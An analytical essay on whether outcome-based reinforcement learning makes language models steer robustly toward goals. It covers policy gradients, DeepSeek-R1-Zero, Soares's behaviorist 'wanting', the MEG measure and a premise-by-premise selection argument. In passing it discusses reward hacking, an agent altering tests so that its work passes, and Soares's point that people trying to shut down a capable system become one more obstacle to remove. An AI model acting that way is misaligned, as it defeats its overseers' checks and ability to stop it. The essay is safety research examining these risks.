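# Does training on outcomes select for goal-pursuing behavior, whatever the mechanism inside?

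## How training on outcomes changes a model

Outcome-based training rewards an AI system based only on the result of each attempt at a task, not the steps that led to it. Some AI safety researchers argue that, on demanding tasks, such training strengthens whatever tendencies reliably produce the rewarded results, so the system comes to steer toward outcomes whether or not anything inside it "wants" them. Whether they are right depends first on what a reward does to a model.

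### Policies, episodes and rewards

The systems in question are mostly large language models, which are neural networks that produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. They have billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the model learns to predict text. Developers feed it enormous quantities of writing, much of it from the web, and adjust the weights so that the model assigns a higher probability to the token that actually came next.

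Given any text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by reward, this is already a policy, meaning a mapping from what a model observes to the probabilities of its actions. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) follows the usual formal treatment, in which each token is an action and the text so far is the observation. An episode is one complete attempt at a task. It starts with the prompt and ends when the model produces a special end marker or reaches a length limit. The attempt then receives a number, called the reward.

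Researchers can divide an episode into actions largely as they find convenient. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, counted each step of written reasoning as one action. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, describe older fine-tuning methods as the limiting case, where the whole response is a single action and the episode then ends. They contrast this with "agentic" training, where the model's actions include calling tools and changing its surroundings, and where it sees only part of its situation. Such an episode might consist of reading a bug report, searching the code, editing a file and running the tests. The horizon, meaning how far ahead consequences count, then covers the whole sequence.

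In many earlier systems, the reward came from a second neural network trained to imitate human preferences. Since 2024, developers have relied heavily on rewards for answers that a program can check. *Tulu 3* (2024) named this method "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". The model receives a fixed reward if its answer is verifiably correct and zero otherwise. The program typically checks code by running a test suite and mathematics by comparing the answer with a known one. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no discount for delay, the expected reward equals the probability of success.

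*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a particularly clean example of training on outcomes. Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek took a pretrained model that had not been fine-tuned, gave it problems in mathematics, coding and logic, and rewarded correct final answers. A second reward, of equal weight, went to responses that put the reasoning and the answer between the right tags, but the researchers placed no constraint on the content of the reasoning. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, and the run lasted 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million scored attempts. The resulting model is called DeepSeek-R1-Zero. It is a better example of outcome-based training than the better-known DeepSeek-R1, whose training also included human-style example dialogues and rewards from learned models of helpfulness and safety.

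A checkable reward is only as good as its checker. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes such rewards as reliable and not directly open to manipulation by the policy, while *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that a policy will aggressively exploit the gaps in a test suite that is not exhaustive. These claims are compatible up to a point. A model that can only write an answer cannot alter the tests, but it can write a wrong answer that passes them. The first claim is much weaker for an agent with write access to the test directory, because the agent could change the tests themselves.

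### Rewarding steps instead of results

The alternative is process-based feedback, which rewards individual steps based on a judge's assessment, without waiting for the final result. The research organization Ought describes the contrast in *The spectrum* (2022), using a business adviser as one example. An outcome-based adviser learns from the eventual returns on its decisions, and so drifts toward actions that look good in hindsight. A process-based adviser learns to imitate actions that a human supervisor, with time to examine them beforehand, thinks are good. Most real systems fall between the two. Zhang and colleagues' formula for agentic rewards, for instance, has one term for completing the task and another for progress at a given step.

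Ought favored training on process over training on outcomes, partly because long tasks often yield no outcome data, and partly because a capable enough system will find ways to score well on outcomes that its designers would hate. But it conceded that end-to-end training on outcomes can almost always do better on any single metric.

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared training on final answers with training on reasoning steps, using a 70-billion-parameter model on grade-school math problems. A model that learned from final answers alone got 23.5% of them wrong, close to the 22.3% for a model that learned to imitate human-written solutions step by step. The quality of the reasoning differed more. Among problems with a correct final answer, human raters found at least one bad step in 12.4% of solutions from reinforcement learning on final answers, and in 3.8% from the best process-based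 method. The raters often disagreed, and the 12.4% figure becomes 2.1% if both must object to a solution and 22.8% if one objection is enough, so I would trust the direction of the gap more than its size.

One result makes the difference between the two methods less clear. Uesato and colleagues also trained a scoring network only on whether each solution ended in the right answer. Its judgments of single steps agreed better with human judgments of those steps than with the labels it was trained on. Reinforcement learning against this scorer reduced the rate of bad reasoning to 5.5%. The researchers note that the effect may be specific to simple arithmetic problems.

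DeepSeek tried process rewards early on but dropped them in favor of outcome-based training for practical reasons. According to the reconstruction in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), its researchers found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and hard to judge whether an intermediate step was correct. They also thought that using a model trained to judge steps would inevitably encourage reward hacking, in which the model being trained earns high scores without doing the intended work.

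### The update rule

How does a number at the end of an episode alter billions of weights? Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, gave the basic rule, which he named REINFORCE and which researchers now call a policy gradient. For an episode of $T$ steps with a single reward at the end, it reads

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,(r-b)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t).$$

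$\theta$ stands for the weights and $\Delta\theta$ for the change in them. At step $t$ the model observed $s_t$ and took action $a_t$, and $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability its policy gave that action. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the direction to move the weights to make the action more probable. The reward is $r$, and the learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. The baseline $b$ is a reference level, often the average reward, that makes single updates less noisy without changing the average update. With $b = 0$, the update is proportional to the reward times the gradient of the log-probability of the actions taken.

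The logarithm comes from differentiating the expected reward, which is the sum over all possible episodes $\tau$ of $p_\theta(\tau)\,r(\tau)$, the probability of each episode times its reward. Since $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$, the gradient of this sum is the average of $r(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau)$ over episodes that the model produces. The probability of an episode is a product of the model's action probabilities and the environment's responses, and the logarithm turns this product into a sum. The environment's terms do not contain $\theta$, so their gradient is zero. A trainer can therefore estimate the gradient by running attempts and scoring them, without knowing why any of them worked. Williams proved that the average update points in a direction that increases expected reward, wherever such a direction exists.

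DeepSeek's method is related to this rule, with additions for stability. It takes each attempt's reward, subtracts the mean reward of all attempts at the same question, and divides by the standard deviation of those rewards. If 4 of 16 attempts are correct and only correctness is rewarded, each correct attempt gets a weight of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58.

Observations, actions, probabilities and a reward all appear in the formula, and no description of motives does. Nor does any statement of what the designers were after. Sutton and Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, advise that a goal should specify what we want to achieve and not how, which is sound advice to the person writing the reward function, but the function's text never reaches the weights. Only its verdicts do. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, presses this point. He proposes to replace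 the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", because in methods of this family a reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations, and does not hand the network a goal to adopt. (The gradient term does depend on the network's current weights, so it is a further matter whether the rule is indifferent to the mechanism behind an action.)

Stanford's *Policy Gradients* lecture slides (2026) describe a simulated humanoid robot whose reward is its forward speed. In a few early attempts, the robot falls forward, falls backward, stands still, or takes a small step and then topples back. The update encourages falling forward, which nobody intended, because that moved the robot forward fastest among the behaviors it tried. The rule can only strengthen what the policy already does at least some of the time.

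### Stopping or retrying

Suppose that a model faces a programming task and can run the tests before it submits. Any one attempt passes with probability 0.3, independently of the others, and extra attempts cost nothing. Consider two dispositions, a disposition being a stable tendency to act in a certain way under certain conditions:

- "Stop" submits the first attempt, whatever the tests show. It succeeds with probability 0.3.
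- "Retry" makes up to three attempts and submits the first that passes. It fails only if all three fail, so it succeeds with probability $1 - 0.7^3 = 0.657$.

Suppose the model chooses between them at the start of each episode, and its probability of retrying is $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $z$ is a single number called the retry logit. At $z = 0$ the model retries half the time. The gradient of the log-probability of its choice with respect to $z$ is $1-p$ if it retries and $-p$ if it stops. The possible episodes, and how much each changes $z$ at a learning rate of 1, are as follows.

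| Episode | Probability | Push, no baseline | Push, baseline 0.4785 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry, success | 0.3285 | +0.500 | +0.261 |
| Retry, failure | 0.1715 | 0 | −0.239 |
| Stop, success | 0.1500 | −0.500 | −0.261 |
| Stop, failure | 0.3500 | 0 | +0.239 |
| Average | | +0.089 | +0.089 |

The baseline here is the average reward. A successful episode of stopping makes stopping more likely, so retrying becomes more likely on average only because it succeeds more often. The average update is $p(1-p)$ times the difference in success rates, or $0.25 \times 0.357 = 0.089$. One step of that size moves the probability of retrying from 0.5 to about 0.522. If each step applies the average update, the probability passes 0.9 after about 37 steps.

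By the same arithmetic, the strength of the push toward retrying depends on the tasks. If a single attempt passes 95% of the time, retrying adds only five percentage points to the pass rate, and the push is about a seventh as strong. If a single attempt passes 1% of the time, three attempts raise the pass rate to barely 3%, and the push is weaker still. The push is strongest when a single attempt passes a little over 40% of the time. It also depends on how often the pretrained model already retries. A model that retries in one episode out of a hundred gets a push about 25 times smaller than one that retries in half of them.

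Process-based feedback could lead to a different result because it judges each step, whereas the test result shows only whether an attempt succeeded. A judge might mark down a second attempt made without working out why the first failed, or give credit for a careful diagnosis of that failure even when all three attempts fail.

The example is easy because it has a parameter that controls only retrying. A real network has no such parameter. The update changes many weights that also affect what the model does on other tasks, and Turner observes that selecting for reward equally selects for whatever reliably accompanies it. If the goal in every training maze is the only red object, then rewarding arrival at the goal also rewards arrival at red objects. In the programming task, a habit of rerunning after this particular error message earns 0.657, and so does a general tendency to look for another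 way around whatever blocks the result. The two would lead to different behavior on a task without error messages. The example therefore doesn't show what else in the model's behavior changes when training strengthens retrying.

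## What it means to steer robustly toward an outcome

The argument about outcome-based training predicts the broader of the two dispositions at the end of the programming example, the disposition to look for a way around any obstacle. To state that prediction properly, we need to describe the behavior without assuming anything about its cause.

In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things in the behaviorist sense* (2023), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, says an AI "wants" an outcome in the behaviorist sense if it causes that outcome "across a wide array of starting setups and despite a wide variety of obstacles". An observer would see the system keep returning to the same target after something knocks it off course. Steering robustly toward an outcome means the same thing.

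One of his examples is a chess program. A good program reliably steers the board to a position where its opponent is in checkmate, whatever moves the opponent makes. Its moves differ from game to game because the opponent's do, but the outcome stays the same. His other example comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the same institute. Nobody would say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but we might start to talk about a blender's goals if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself into an outlet. Both blenders do the same thing to an apple, and they differ only in what they do when the jar holds the wrong fruit or the power is off.

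Soares says that this kind of wanting comes in degrees. Systems differ in how many starting points they can handle, how many kinds of obstacle they can get past, and how often they succeed. An increase in one of these does not always come with an increase in the others. A chess program beats any human player but can do nothing about an obstacle off the board, while a rat can get past a great many obstacles on the way to food. So the claim that one system steers more robustly than another has a clear meaning only if it specifies the outcome and the range of conditions.

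### Earlier versions of the idea

William James drew the distinction in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890) by comparing Romeo with iron filings. Filings move straight toward a magnet, and if someone puts a card in between, they press against the card and stay there. Romeo also moves straight toward Juliet, but if someone builds a wall between them, he climbs it or finds another way round. He keeps the same end and changes his path as often as he must, while the filings follow a fixed path whether or not it gets them to the magnet. James treated the pursuit of ends, together with choice, as the mark of a mind, which goes further than Soares, who draws no conclusion about what is inside.

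*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) extended the idea to machines. Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics* traces the essay to an unsuccessful wartime attempt by Wiener and Bigelow to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The essay recommends studying any object through its outputs and their relation to its inputs, leaving its internal organization aside. It calls behavior purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed toward some final condition, and admits that this definition is vague. A clock is not purposeful, because its hands have no final position to reach. A gun isn't either, since someone can fire it at random, but a target-seeking torpedo is.

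The torpedo uses negative feedback, meaning that its remaining distance from the goal controls what it does next. Rosenblueth and colleagues contrast this with a snake striking at a frog, which moves too fast to adjust its strike to new information about the frog. An accurate snake can succeed from many starting positions, but it will fail if an obstacle appears after the strike begins. Feedback does not guarantee success either. A machine that corrects too strongly overshoots, then overshoots further the other way, and misses. Patients with damage to the cerebellum spill a glass of water in a similar way, swinging it more and more widely as they bring it to the mouth. Soares's definition does not require feedback and includes any mechanism that gets the system to the outcome, although a system that receives no information about its progress is unlikely to get past many surprises.

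The philosopher Daniel Dennett focused on the person predicting a system rather than on the system itself. In his account of the "intentional stance", we may ascribe goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behavior. Someone who knows that Romeo wants to reach Juliet can predict that he will end up beside her without knowing anything about the wall between them. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) points out that two different goals may predict the same behavior equally well, and that on Dennett's view neither then has a better claim to be the real one.

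### A formal measure

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) based a numerical measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), on Dennett's idea. MEG measures how much better we can predict a system's actions by supposing that it pursues a particular goal than by guessing at random. A utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, represents the goal.

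The calculation starts with every level of success that a policy could achieve on the chosen utility function. For each level, it takes the most random policy that reaches that level, so that the prediction assumes nothing beyond the goal and the degree of competence. It then finds which of these policies best predicts the system's actual behavior. For a single decision among $n$ actions, this gives

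$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\beta}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\log \pi_\beta(a\mid s)-\log\tfrac{1}{n}\right],\qquad \pi_\beta(a\mid s)\propto e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid a,s]}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the system's policy, $s$ is what it observes, $a$ is its action and $U$ is the utility. The parameter $\beta$ represents competence. At $\beta=0$ the predicted policy is random, and as $\beta$ grows it picks the best action more reliably. The second term is the score for random guessing.

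The running example is a mouse in the middle of a corridor, with cheese equally likely to be on the left or the right. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. A mouse that goes toward the cheese 80% of the time is best predicted by $\beta=\log 2$. The average log-probability of its choices is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for guessing, so its score is 0.19. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions. The other entries in the table below follow from the same formula, and the second column is for a corridor where the cheese is always on the right.

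| Mouse | Cheese left or right at random | Cheese always on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Goes toward the cheese 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Always goes toward the cheese | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Always turns right | 0 | 0.69 |
| Moves at random | 0 | 0 |
| Always goes away from the cheese | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The mouse that always turns right shows why the definition of robust steering includes many starting setups. When the cheese never moves, the mouse's habit looks the same as pursuing the cheese, but moving the cheese once is enough to tell them apart. The bottom row reflects an oddity that MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge. Their measure scores a policy that reliably avoids an outcome as highly as one that reliably achieves it, since neither result looks like an accident. They suggest using a minus sign to distinguish the two.

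Another test of the measure used a small grid world, where an agent has to reach a goal square without falling off a cliff while wind sometimes pushes it off course. As the agent's actions were made more random, its score fell toward zero. Enlarging the goal from one square to four also lowered the score of the best policy for that goal, because reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence of directed behavior. But the score stayed high when the algorithm searched for whatever utility function fitted best, because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares and so looked strongly directed toward those squares in particular.

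The score depends on the candidate outcomes, and with enough freedom to choose them, almost any system would count as steering toward one of them. MacDermott and colleagues note that any policy without randomness has the maximum score with respect to its own actions, so scoring a language model with respect to the text it produces would be uninformative. Computing the score also requires the ability to run different policies in the environment, and it may take too much computation for large systems. The score describes behavior only in the situations sampled.

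Rajcic and Søgaard object to the whole project of measuring goal-directedness. If the corridor contains no cheese, every mouse scores zero, but zero is then also the highest possible score, so every mouse is as cheese-directed as a mouse could be. I don't find this very damaging, because a score that measures evidence should be zero where the situation can provide none. Their objection about how finely to describe a goal is harder to answer, since the mouse could be after cheese, this piece of cheese, or relief from hunger. They conclude that the measure describes the fit between a formal model and a system, not an objective property of the system. That may be enough for testing claims about training, because two people who agree on the outcome, the actions and the situations will compute the same number, and they can add situations in which getting cheese and relieving hunger require different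 actions.

### Related ideas that are easy to confuse with it

A machine that solves one puzzle perfectly by replaying a fixed sequence of moves is not steering robustly, because it will fail if someone changes the starting position. A weak system, on the other hand, may aim at an outcome consistently and seldom reach it, so failure alone doesn't show a lack of direction. For this reason, a 2025 method by Everitt and colleagues, described by Rajcic and Søgaard, first estimates what a model can do and then compares its behavior with the best that those abilities allow.

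The definition also doesn't require the system to represent its goal internally. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that learned to find cheese but tracks only something yellow. As long as the cheese is the yellow thing, the mouse will reach it from many starting points without representing cheese at all. They also cite research on mice whose brain activity tracked progress through a task instead of the goal itself. In their own experiment, they trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and a second classifier could not tell from the networks' weights which task each had learned. Classifying points is very different from pursuing an outcome against obstacles, so the result is weak evidence about what a large agent might represent. A system can also represent a goal without pursuing it, as a chess commentator does when explaining how White could win.

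Steering robustly toward an outcome is separate from feeling a desire for it. Soares explicitly makes no claim about whether an AI's internal states resemble a person's feeling of wanting something. A torpedo that follows a turning ship meets the definition to some degree, without any need to suppose that it feels desire.

### Targets that come from a prompt

Suppose someone asks a language-model agent to book a train ticket. The train is full, so the agent tries a later one, and then a different route. If the user asks for a hotel room instead, the same agent works around full hotels. It adapts to obstacles in both cases, but a few words from the user determine which outcome it works toward.

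Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, centered his objection on this in the comments under Soares's post. Nobody disputes, he wrote, that a language model asked how to achieve X will propose methods that respond to obstacles. But if that is all "wanting" means, "you can control what it wants by giving it a different prompt", whereas the arguments for danger from AI depend on people being unable to control or test what an AI wants. He thought that Soares's case switched between two meanings of the word. In the first, any system that completes a long task wanted to complete it, by definition. The claim that a system that wants something will undermine tests and safety measures needs a much stronger meaning, which the definition does not supply.

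Christiano suggested asking a system which action would best achieve X and then which would best achieve Y. If the system wants something in the relevant sense, its answers to both questions should reflect the same want. Otherwise, it may only be good at predicting the consequences of actions. Still, he expected that a system earning high reward in many contexts would be particularly likely to want reward, or something that consistently goes with it. He tied this to general competence, not to long tasks in particular.

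Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI safety researcher, replied that a system which wants only what its prompt tells it to want would be very safe, but would still want things. He thought the definition of wanting should not require that people be unable to control the AI. Whether the ability to do long tasks goes along with wanting is a separate question from whether people will be able to see and control the wants. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, agreed with Christiano about the agents of 2023. People had written the agents' prompts and the software that kept directing them back to the task, and could read the intermediate goals in the models' written reasoning. That left little room for hidden objectives, even if the agent as a whole pursued an outcome for a long time. He added that this reassurance would no longer hold if most of the agents' power came to depend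 on reinforcement learning instead of on imitation and human engineering, and Kokotajlo agreed.

Kokotajlo seems right about the definition and Christiano about the inference. Soares's words apply to the booking agent, which reaches an outcome despite obstacles, but they don't establish that anyone would have trouble changing the outcome. MacDermott and colleagues' measure makes this difference precise. They note that for an agent that takes instructions, the target has to include the instruction. Across a mixture of requests, the booking agent would score low if the target were "a train ticket" and high if it were "whatever the user asked for". An agent to worry about would score high on some outcome that stays the same whatever the request.

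But choosing a system's target does not guarantee control over how it pursues that target. If someone tries to stop the booking agent halfway, the interruption is also an obstacle to getting the ticket. Soares ends with the problem that, for a system good at removing obstacles, people trying to shut it down are one more obstacle. Whether a prompted agent would treat an interruption that way depends on what else it steers toward. In a later review of the post, Steven Byrnes observed that an AI could want both to accomplish a distant goal and to act with integrity, and that integrity could win when the two conflict. Soares's definition allows this, because a system can steer toward several outcomes at once.

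Soares also claims that a system can pursue a target well enough to succeed in training without wanting that target in particular. Early humans wanted food, warmth and admiring friends, which led to descendants in the conditions of the time, so an observer might have concluded that they were trying to leave as many descendants as possible. The invention of birth control showed that this was not what humans wanted. On this view, a prompt could appear to determine what an agent wants across every request in training, while the agent steered toward something else that correlated with satisfying those requests.

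### Four test cases

A thermostat barely meets the standard for steering robustly toward an outcome. It brings a room to 20°C from a cold start and restores the temperature after someone opens a window, but it can't correct for a blown fuse. If someone puts a lamp beside the sensor, the heating stays off and the rest of the room gets cold, so the thermostat is maintaining a reading of 20°C at the sensor, which normally coincides with a warm room. Robust steering comes in degrees, so the notion has to include cases like this at the low end. Little follows from including the thermostat, because it can handle so few obstacles.

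A giant lookup table could list, for every possible sequence of observations, the action that a highly capable agent would take. A machine that reads its actions from this table would behave exactly like the agent, so by Soares's definition it would want the same things to the same degree, although it never computes which action leads where. Anyone who thinks that wanting requires some computation about outcomes will reject this conclusion. In practice, the table would be impossible to build for any varied task. With 10 possible observations at each of 50 steps, it needs $10^{50}$ entries. In a related remark that another commenter quoted in the thread, Soares argued that a complete advance plan for a series of biology experiments would need a branch for every possible result, so a plan of manageable size has to include something that interprets the results as they arrive. But a table can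 play tic-tac-toe perfectly, because the game has only a few thousand positions.

A chess engine steers very robustly on the board, where a strong opponent looks for the obstacles most likely to defeat it, but it does not steer at all off the board. If someone unplugs the computer, the engine does not try to restore the power, whereas Yudkowsky's imaginary blender would. A system can therefore be superhuman at reaching an outcome and still not respond at all to most of the things that could prevent that outcome, if its training or design never involved them.

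A firm can build a bridge over six years even if each employee cares only about finishing today's task. When a supplier goes bankrupt, finding a new one becomes somebody's task for the day, and the bridge still gets built. The firm steers robustly toward the bridge, though no employee does. Greenblatt similarly compared the model in a language-model agent to a short-sighted employee whom a manager with longer-term aims keeps redirecting. Another commenter answered that real firms are full of people who want things, since employees want to satisfy their bosses, who want to satisfy theirs. Either way, whether "the AI" steers toward a distant outcome depends on whether the term refers to the model alone or to the model together with the people and software that direct it.

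Greenblatt also described how training could produce such a division of labor. An AI could be given an objective that will take six months, with a person rating each hour of its work by how much it seems to help. This process-based feedback trains the model to do an hour's work that the rater will approve of, and the rater supplies the direction over the six months. If the reward depended only on the final result, the model would have to find its own way back to the objective after each setback.

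## The selection argument, premise by premise

The case for expecting a model trained on final results to find its own way back after a setback has five premises:

1. Outcome-based training strengthens whatever behavior produced success.
2. Demanding tasks bring obstacles that nobody can list in advance.
3. On such tasks, fixed routines fail and policies that re-route toward the outcome succeed.
4. Training can find re-routing and strengthen it.
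5. What training strengthens is general enough to show beyond the training tasks.

If all five premises are true, outcome-based training on demanding tasks produces systems that steer robustly toward outcomes, even in situations that training never covered. None of the premises is about what happens inside the system. The update rule makes premise 1 the least controversial, as long as "whatever produced success" includes habits that merely accompanied it. Premises 2 and 3 concern tasks, so we can examine them without training anything. Premises 4 and 5 concern what neural networks learn, which only experiments can settle.

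### Arguing from training and arguing from success

Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022) starts with a hypothetical company, Magma, that trains a model called Alex through "human feedback on diverse tasks". Alex first learns to predict and imitate, then goes through reinforcement learning on programming, games, forecasting and many other tasks, with rewards based on human judgments and other measures of performance.

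Cotra argues for premise 5 by analogy with predicting text. A model that has to predict many kinds of text only moderately well can rely on crude statistics. A model that has to predict one narrow kind very well, such as *New York Times* wedding announcements, can memorize them. If it has to predict many kinds very well, crude statistics aren't accurate enough and there is too much to memorize, so training pushes it toward principles that also apply to text it has never seen, such as how cause and effect works. Cotra expects reinforcement learning to produce general skills in the same way if the tasks are both varied and difficult. The argument depends on both conditions, and she suggests that the systems that mastered the video games Dota and StarCraft, each trained on a single game, memorized many sequences of moves.

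Cotra assumes, rather than argues, that this training makes Alex good at creative plans for long-term goals, and works out what would follow. She finds the assumption plausible mainly because Magma wants such a model and would design tasks to promote long-range planning. The training she imagines is only partly outcome-based, since human raters look at Alex's actions as well as the results, and might give a win by cheating much less reward than an honest loss.

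Soares starts with an AI that already completes long tasks in a large, partly hidden world full of surprises. If every new obstacle sent it toward a different target, it would not reliably hit its original one, so a system that does must keep turning back toward that target. Barnett and Gillen (2024) develop this version at length in *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes of Training Powerful AI*, asking what would have to be true of an AI that could do new science on the scale of the Manhattan Project or a cure for cancer.

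Soares, Barnett and Gillen all assume that the AI succeeds, so they don't need premise 1 or premise 4. Their conditional claim still stands if training never produces such a system, but it gives no reason to think that any particular model's training is producing one. Someone who wants to predict the effect of next year's training run needs to argue in Cotra's direction and defend premise 4 rather than assume it.

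Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) offer a partial defense in *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They discuss tenacity, the tendency to keep going after something when it proves hard to get. Early humans who actively pursued a hot meal or a sharper axe did better than those who lay about looking at the water, so natural selection favored lasting drives. The analogy shows that one blind selection process produced tenacity, but not that gradient updates on a language model will, since the two processes differ in what they change and where they start.

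Their other reason is commercial. *Can we just train AIs to be more passive and docile?*, from the same supplement, notes that some AI systems have acted a bit lazy and that the companies retrained them to push harder. They argue that perseverance is hard to separate from useful work, and increasingly so as tasks become more difficult. On this account, selection happens twice. The reward strengthens some behaviors within a training run, and developers then change the training if the resulting model gives up too easily. Premise 4 could therefore come true even if the first, simplest form of training did not produce re-routing. But developers can also retrain a model that pushes too hard, so this second kind of selection favors whatever they notice and their customers want, which may include stopping to ask.

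### A definition of consequentialist goals

Barnett and Gillen call a goal consequentialist if we can judge success entirely by looking at the future state of the world, whatever path led there. They express this with mutual information, which measures how much learning one thing reduces our uncertainty about another:

$$\mathrm{MI}(a_{0..t};\,g \mid s_{t..t+k}) \le \epsilon.$$

Here $a_{0..t}$ are the early actions, $s_{t..t+k}$ is a short run of later states, $g$ is whether the AI achieved the goal, and $\epsilon$ is a small number. The inequality means that once we know those later states, knowing the early actions adds almost no information about whether the AI achieved the goal.

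Suppose a traveler always reaches London by train but buys a ticket only half the time. If the goal is to be in London, knowing that the traveler arrived is enough to tell whether the goal was met, so the mutual information is zero. If the goal is to get to London without cheating the railway, we also need to know whether the traveler bought a ticket. Both possibilities are equally likely, so the mutual information is one bit and this goal is not consequentialist.

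The definition has a mirror image for constraints on conduct, such as "always buy a ticket":

$$\mathrm{MI}(s_{t..t+k};\,c \mid a_{0..t}, s_{0..t}) \le \epsilon.$$

Here $c$ is whether the AI kept to the constraint. Once we know what the traveler did early on, we learn nothing more about $c$ from where the journey ended. Barnett and Gillen accept that a system can have goals of both kinds, like a chess player who aims for checkmate and makes only legal moves. They expect the consequentialist part to drive most of the problem-solving.

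Whether a goal is consequentialist depends on what we include in the state. If the later state includes a used ticket in the traveler's pocket, "be in London having paid" becomes a consequentialist goal. Barnett and Gillen partly anticipate this problem, noting in a footnote that the definition works better if the states include only facts relevant to the goal. The definition also classifies goals without measuring how reliably a system achieves them. A weak system and a capable one can have the same consequentialist goal, so the claim that success requires re-routing needs separate support.

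### Ten steps and fifty steps

Suppose each step of a task has an independent 10% chance of an obstacle. A fixed routine fails at the first obstacle, so it finishes ten steps with probability $0.9^{10}$, or 35%. Another policy recovers from 80% of obstacles by finding a different route, so it fails at only 2% of steps and finishes ten with probability $0.98^{10}$, or 82%. Over fifty steps, the fixed routine finishes 0.5% of the time and the re-routing policy 36%. The ratio of their success rates grows from 2.3 at ten steps to about 71 at fifty, doubling roughly every eight steps.

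The numbers support premise 3 under their assumptions, but they depend as much on the rate of obstacles as on the length of the task. With a 1% chance of an obstacle per step, the fixed routine finishes fifty steps about 60% of the time and the re-routing policy about 90%, a ratio of only 1.5. People can also lower the rate of obstacles by changing the task instead of the policy. A commenter on Soares's post pointed out that assembly lines, industrial standards and control systems have long automated lengthy work. Factories mostly prevent surprises, so their machines don't need to handle many.

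Training can also push only weakly toward a disposition when the ratio is high. In the simple policy-gradient model, the average push is proportional to the difference between success rates. It is 47 percentage points at ten steps, peaks at about 55 near twenty, and falls to 36 at fifty and 13 at a hundred. On the longest tasks, a success is the strongest evidence of which policy produced it, but very few attempts succeed.

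The difficulty is worse if re-routing is rare at the start. Suppose a model re-routes in one episode in a hundred and otherwise follows the fixed routine. Over fifty steps, fewer than 1% of its episodes succeed. A batch of 16 attempts at the same question, the number DeepSeek used, will contain no successes about 87% of the time. If every attempt gets the same reward, the update is zero. So lengthening the task makes premise 3 more plausible and premise 4 less so, unless something else supplies successful attempts, such as easier versions of the task or a pretrained model that already re-routes fairly often.

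### Obstacles that nobody can list

A recovery rate of 80% could come from a general ability to find new routes. It could also come from a long list of remedies, such as "If the package won't install, try an older version." Each remedy is a heuristic, a rule that works in the situations where it was learned and does not compute what the goal requires. Both policies get the same score in the calculation above. Premise 2 is supposed to separate them, because the list doesn't help with an obstacle that none of its remedies fit.

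Suppose a list of remedies works on 80% of the occasions it covers and on none of the others. The table compares it with the other two policies when obstacles occur at 10% of steps.

| Policy | Fails per step | Finishes 10 steps | Finishes 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed routine | 10% | 35% | 0.5% |
| Remedies for half of the obstacles | 6% | 54% | 4.5% |
| Remedies for nine-tenths of the obstacles | 2.8% | 75% | 24% |
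| Finds a new route past 80% of all obstacles | 2% | 82% | 36% |

Over fifty steps, a list of remedies that covers nine-tenths of the obstacles does two-thirds as well as a general ability to re-route, and a list that covers half does about an eighth as well. Premise 2 therefore has to be that obstacles nobody expected are common compared with those for which the model already has a remedy. A model that has learned to predict much of the web begins training on outcomes with an enormous number of remedies.

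Barnett and Gillen's examples of unlisted obstacles are persuasive for the work they have in mind. An AI designing a fusion rocket would have to test a supplier's steel and, if it is poor, renegotiate or find another supplier. A coding assistant trying to write extremely fast programs might have to investigate odd behavior in the hardware. In research, later steps depend on discoveries that nobody has made yet. But Barnett and Gillen concede that some economically useful work, such as relatively simple programming, lacks these features.

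Yudkowsky and Soares similarly allow that an AI might be able to cure Alzheimer's disease without a strong tendency to persist, if some simple drug turns out to work. They find this less likely for cancer, and much less likely for aging. Soares had earlier said that people might cure cancer with a vast amount of fast trial and error. So the difficulty of a goal doesn't reliably predict how surprising the route to it will be.

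The tasks that support premise 2 also differ from the tasks used in training. To train on outcomes, a developer has to run and score many attempts. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training involved millions, which would be impossible for a task like the Manhattan Project. Tasks that can be repeated that often are likely to be shorter and to present the same obstacles again and again. Ryan Greenblatt made a related point in the discussion of Soares's post, describing training mostly on long-run results as very expensive, even for tasks of about two hours.

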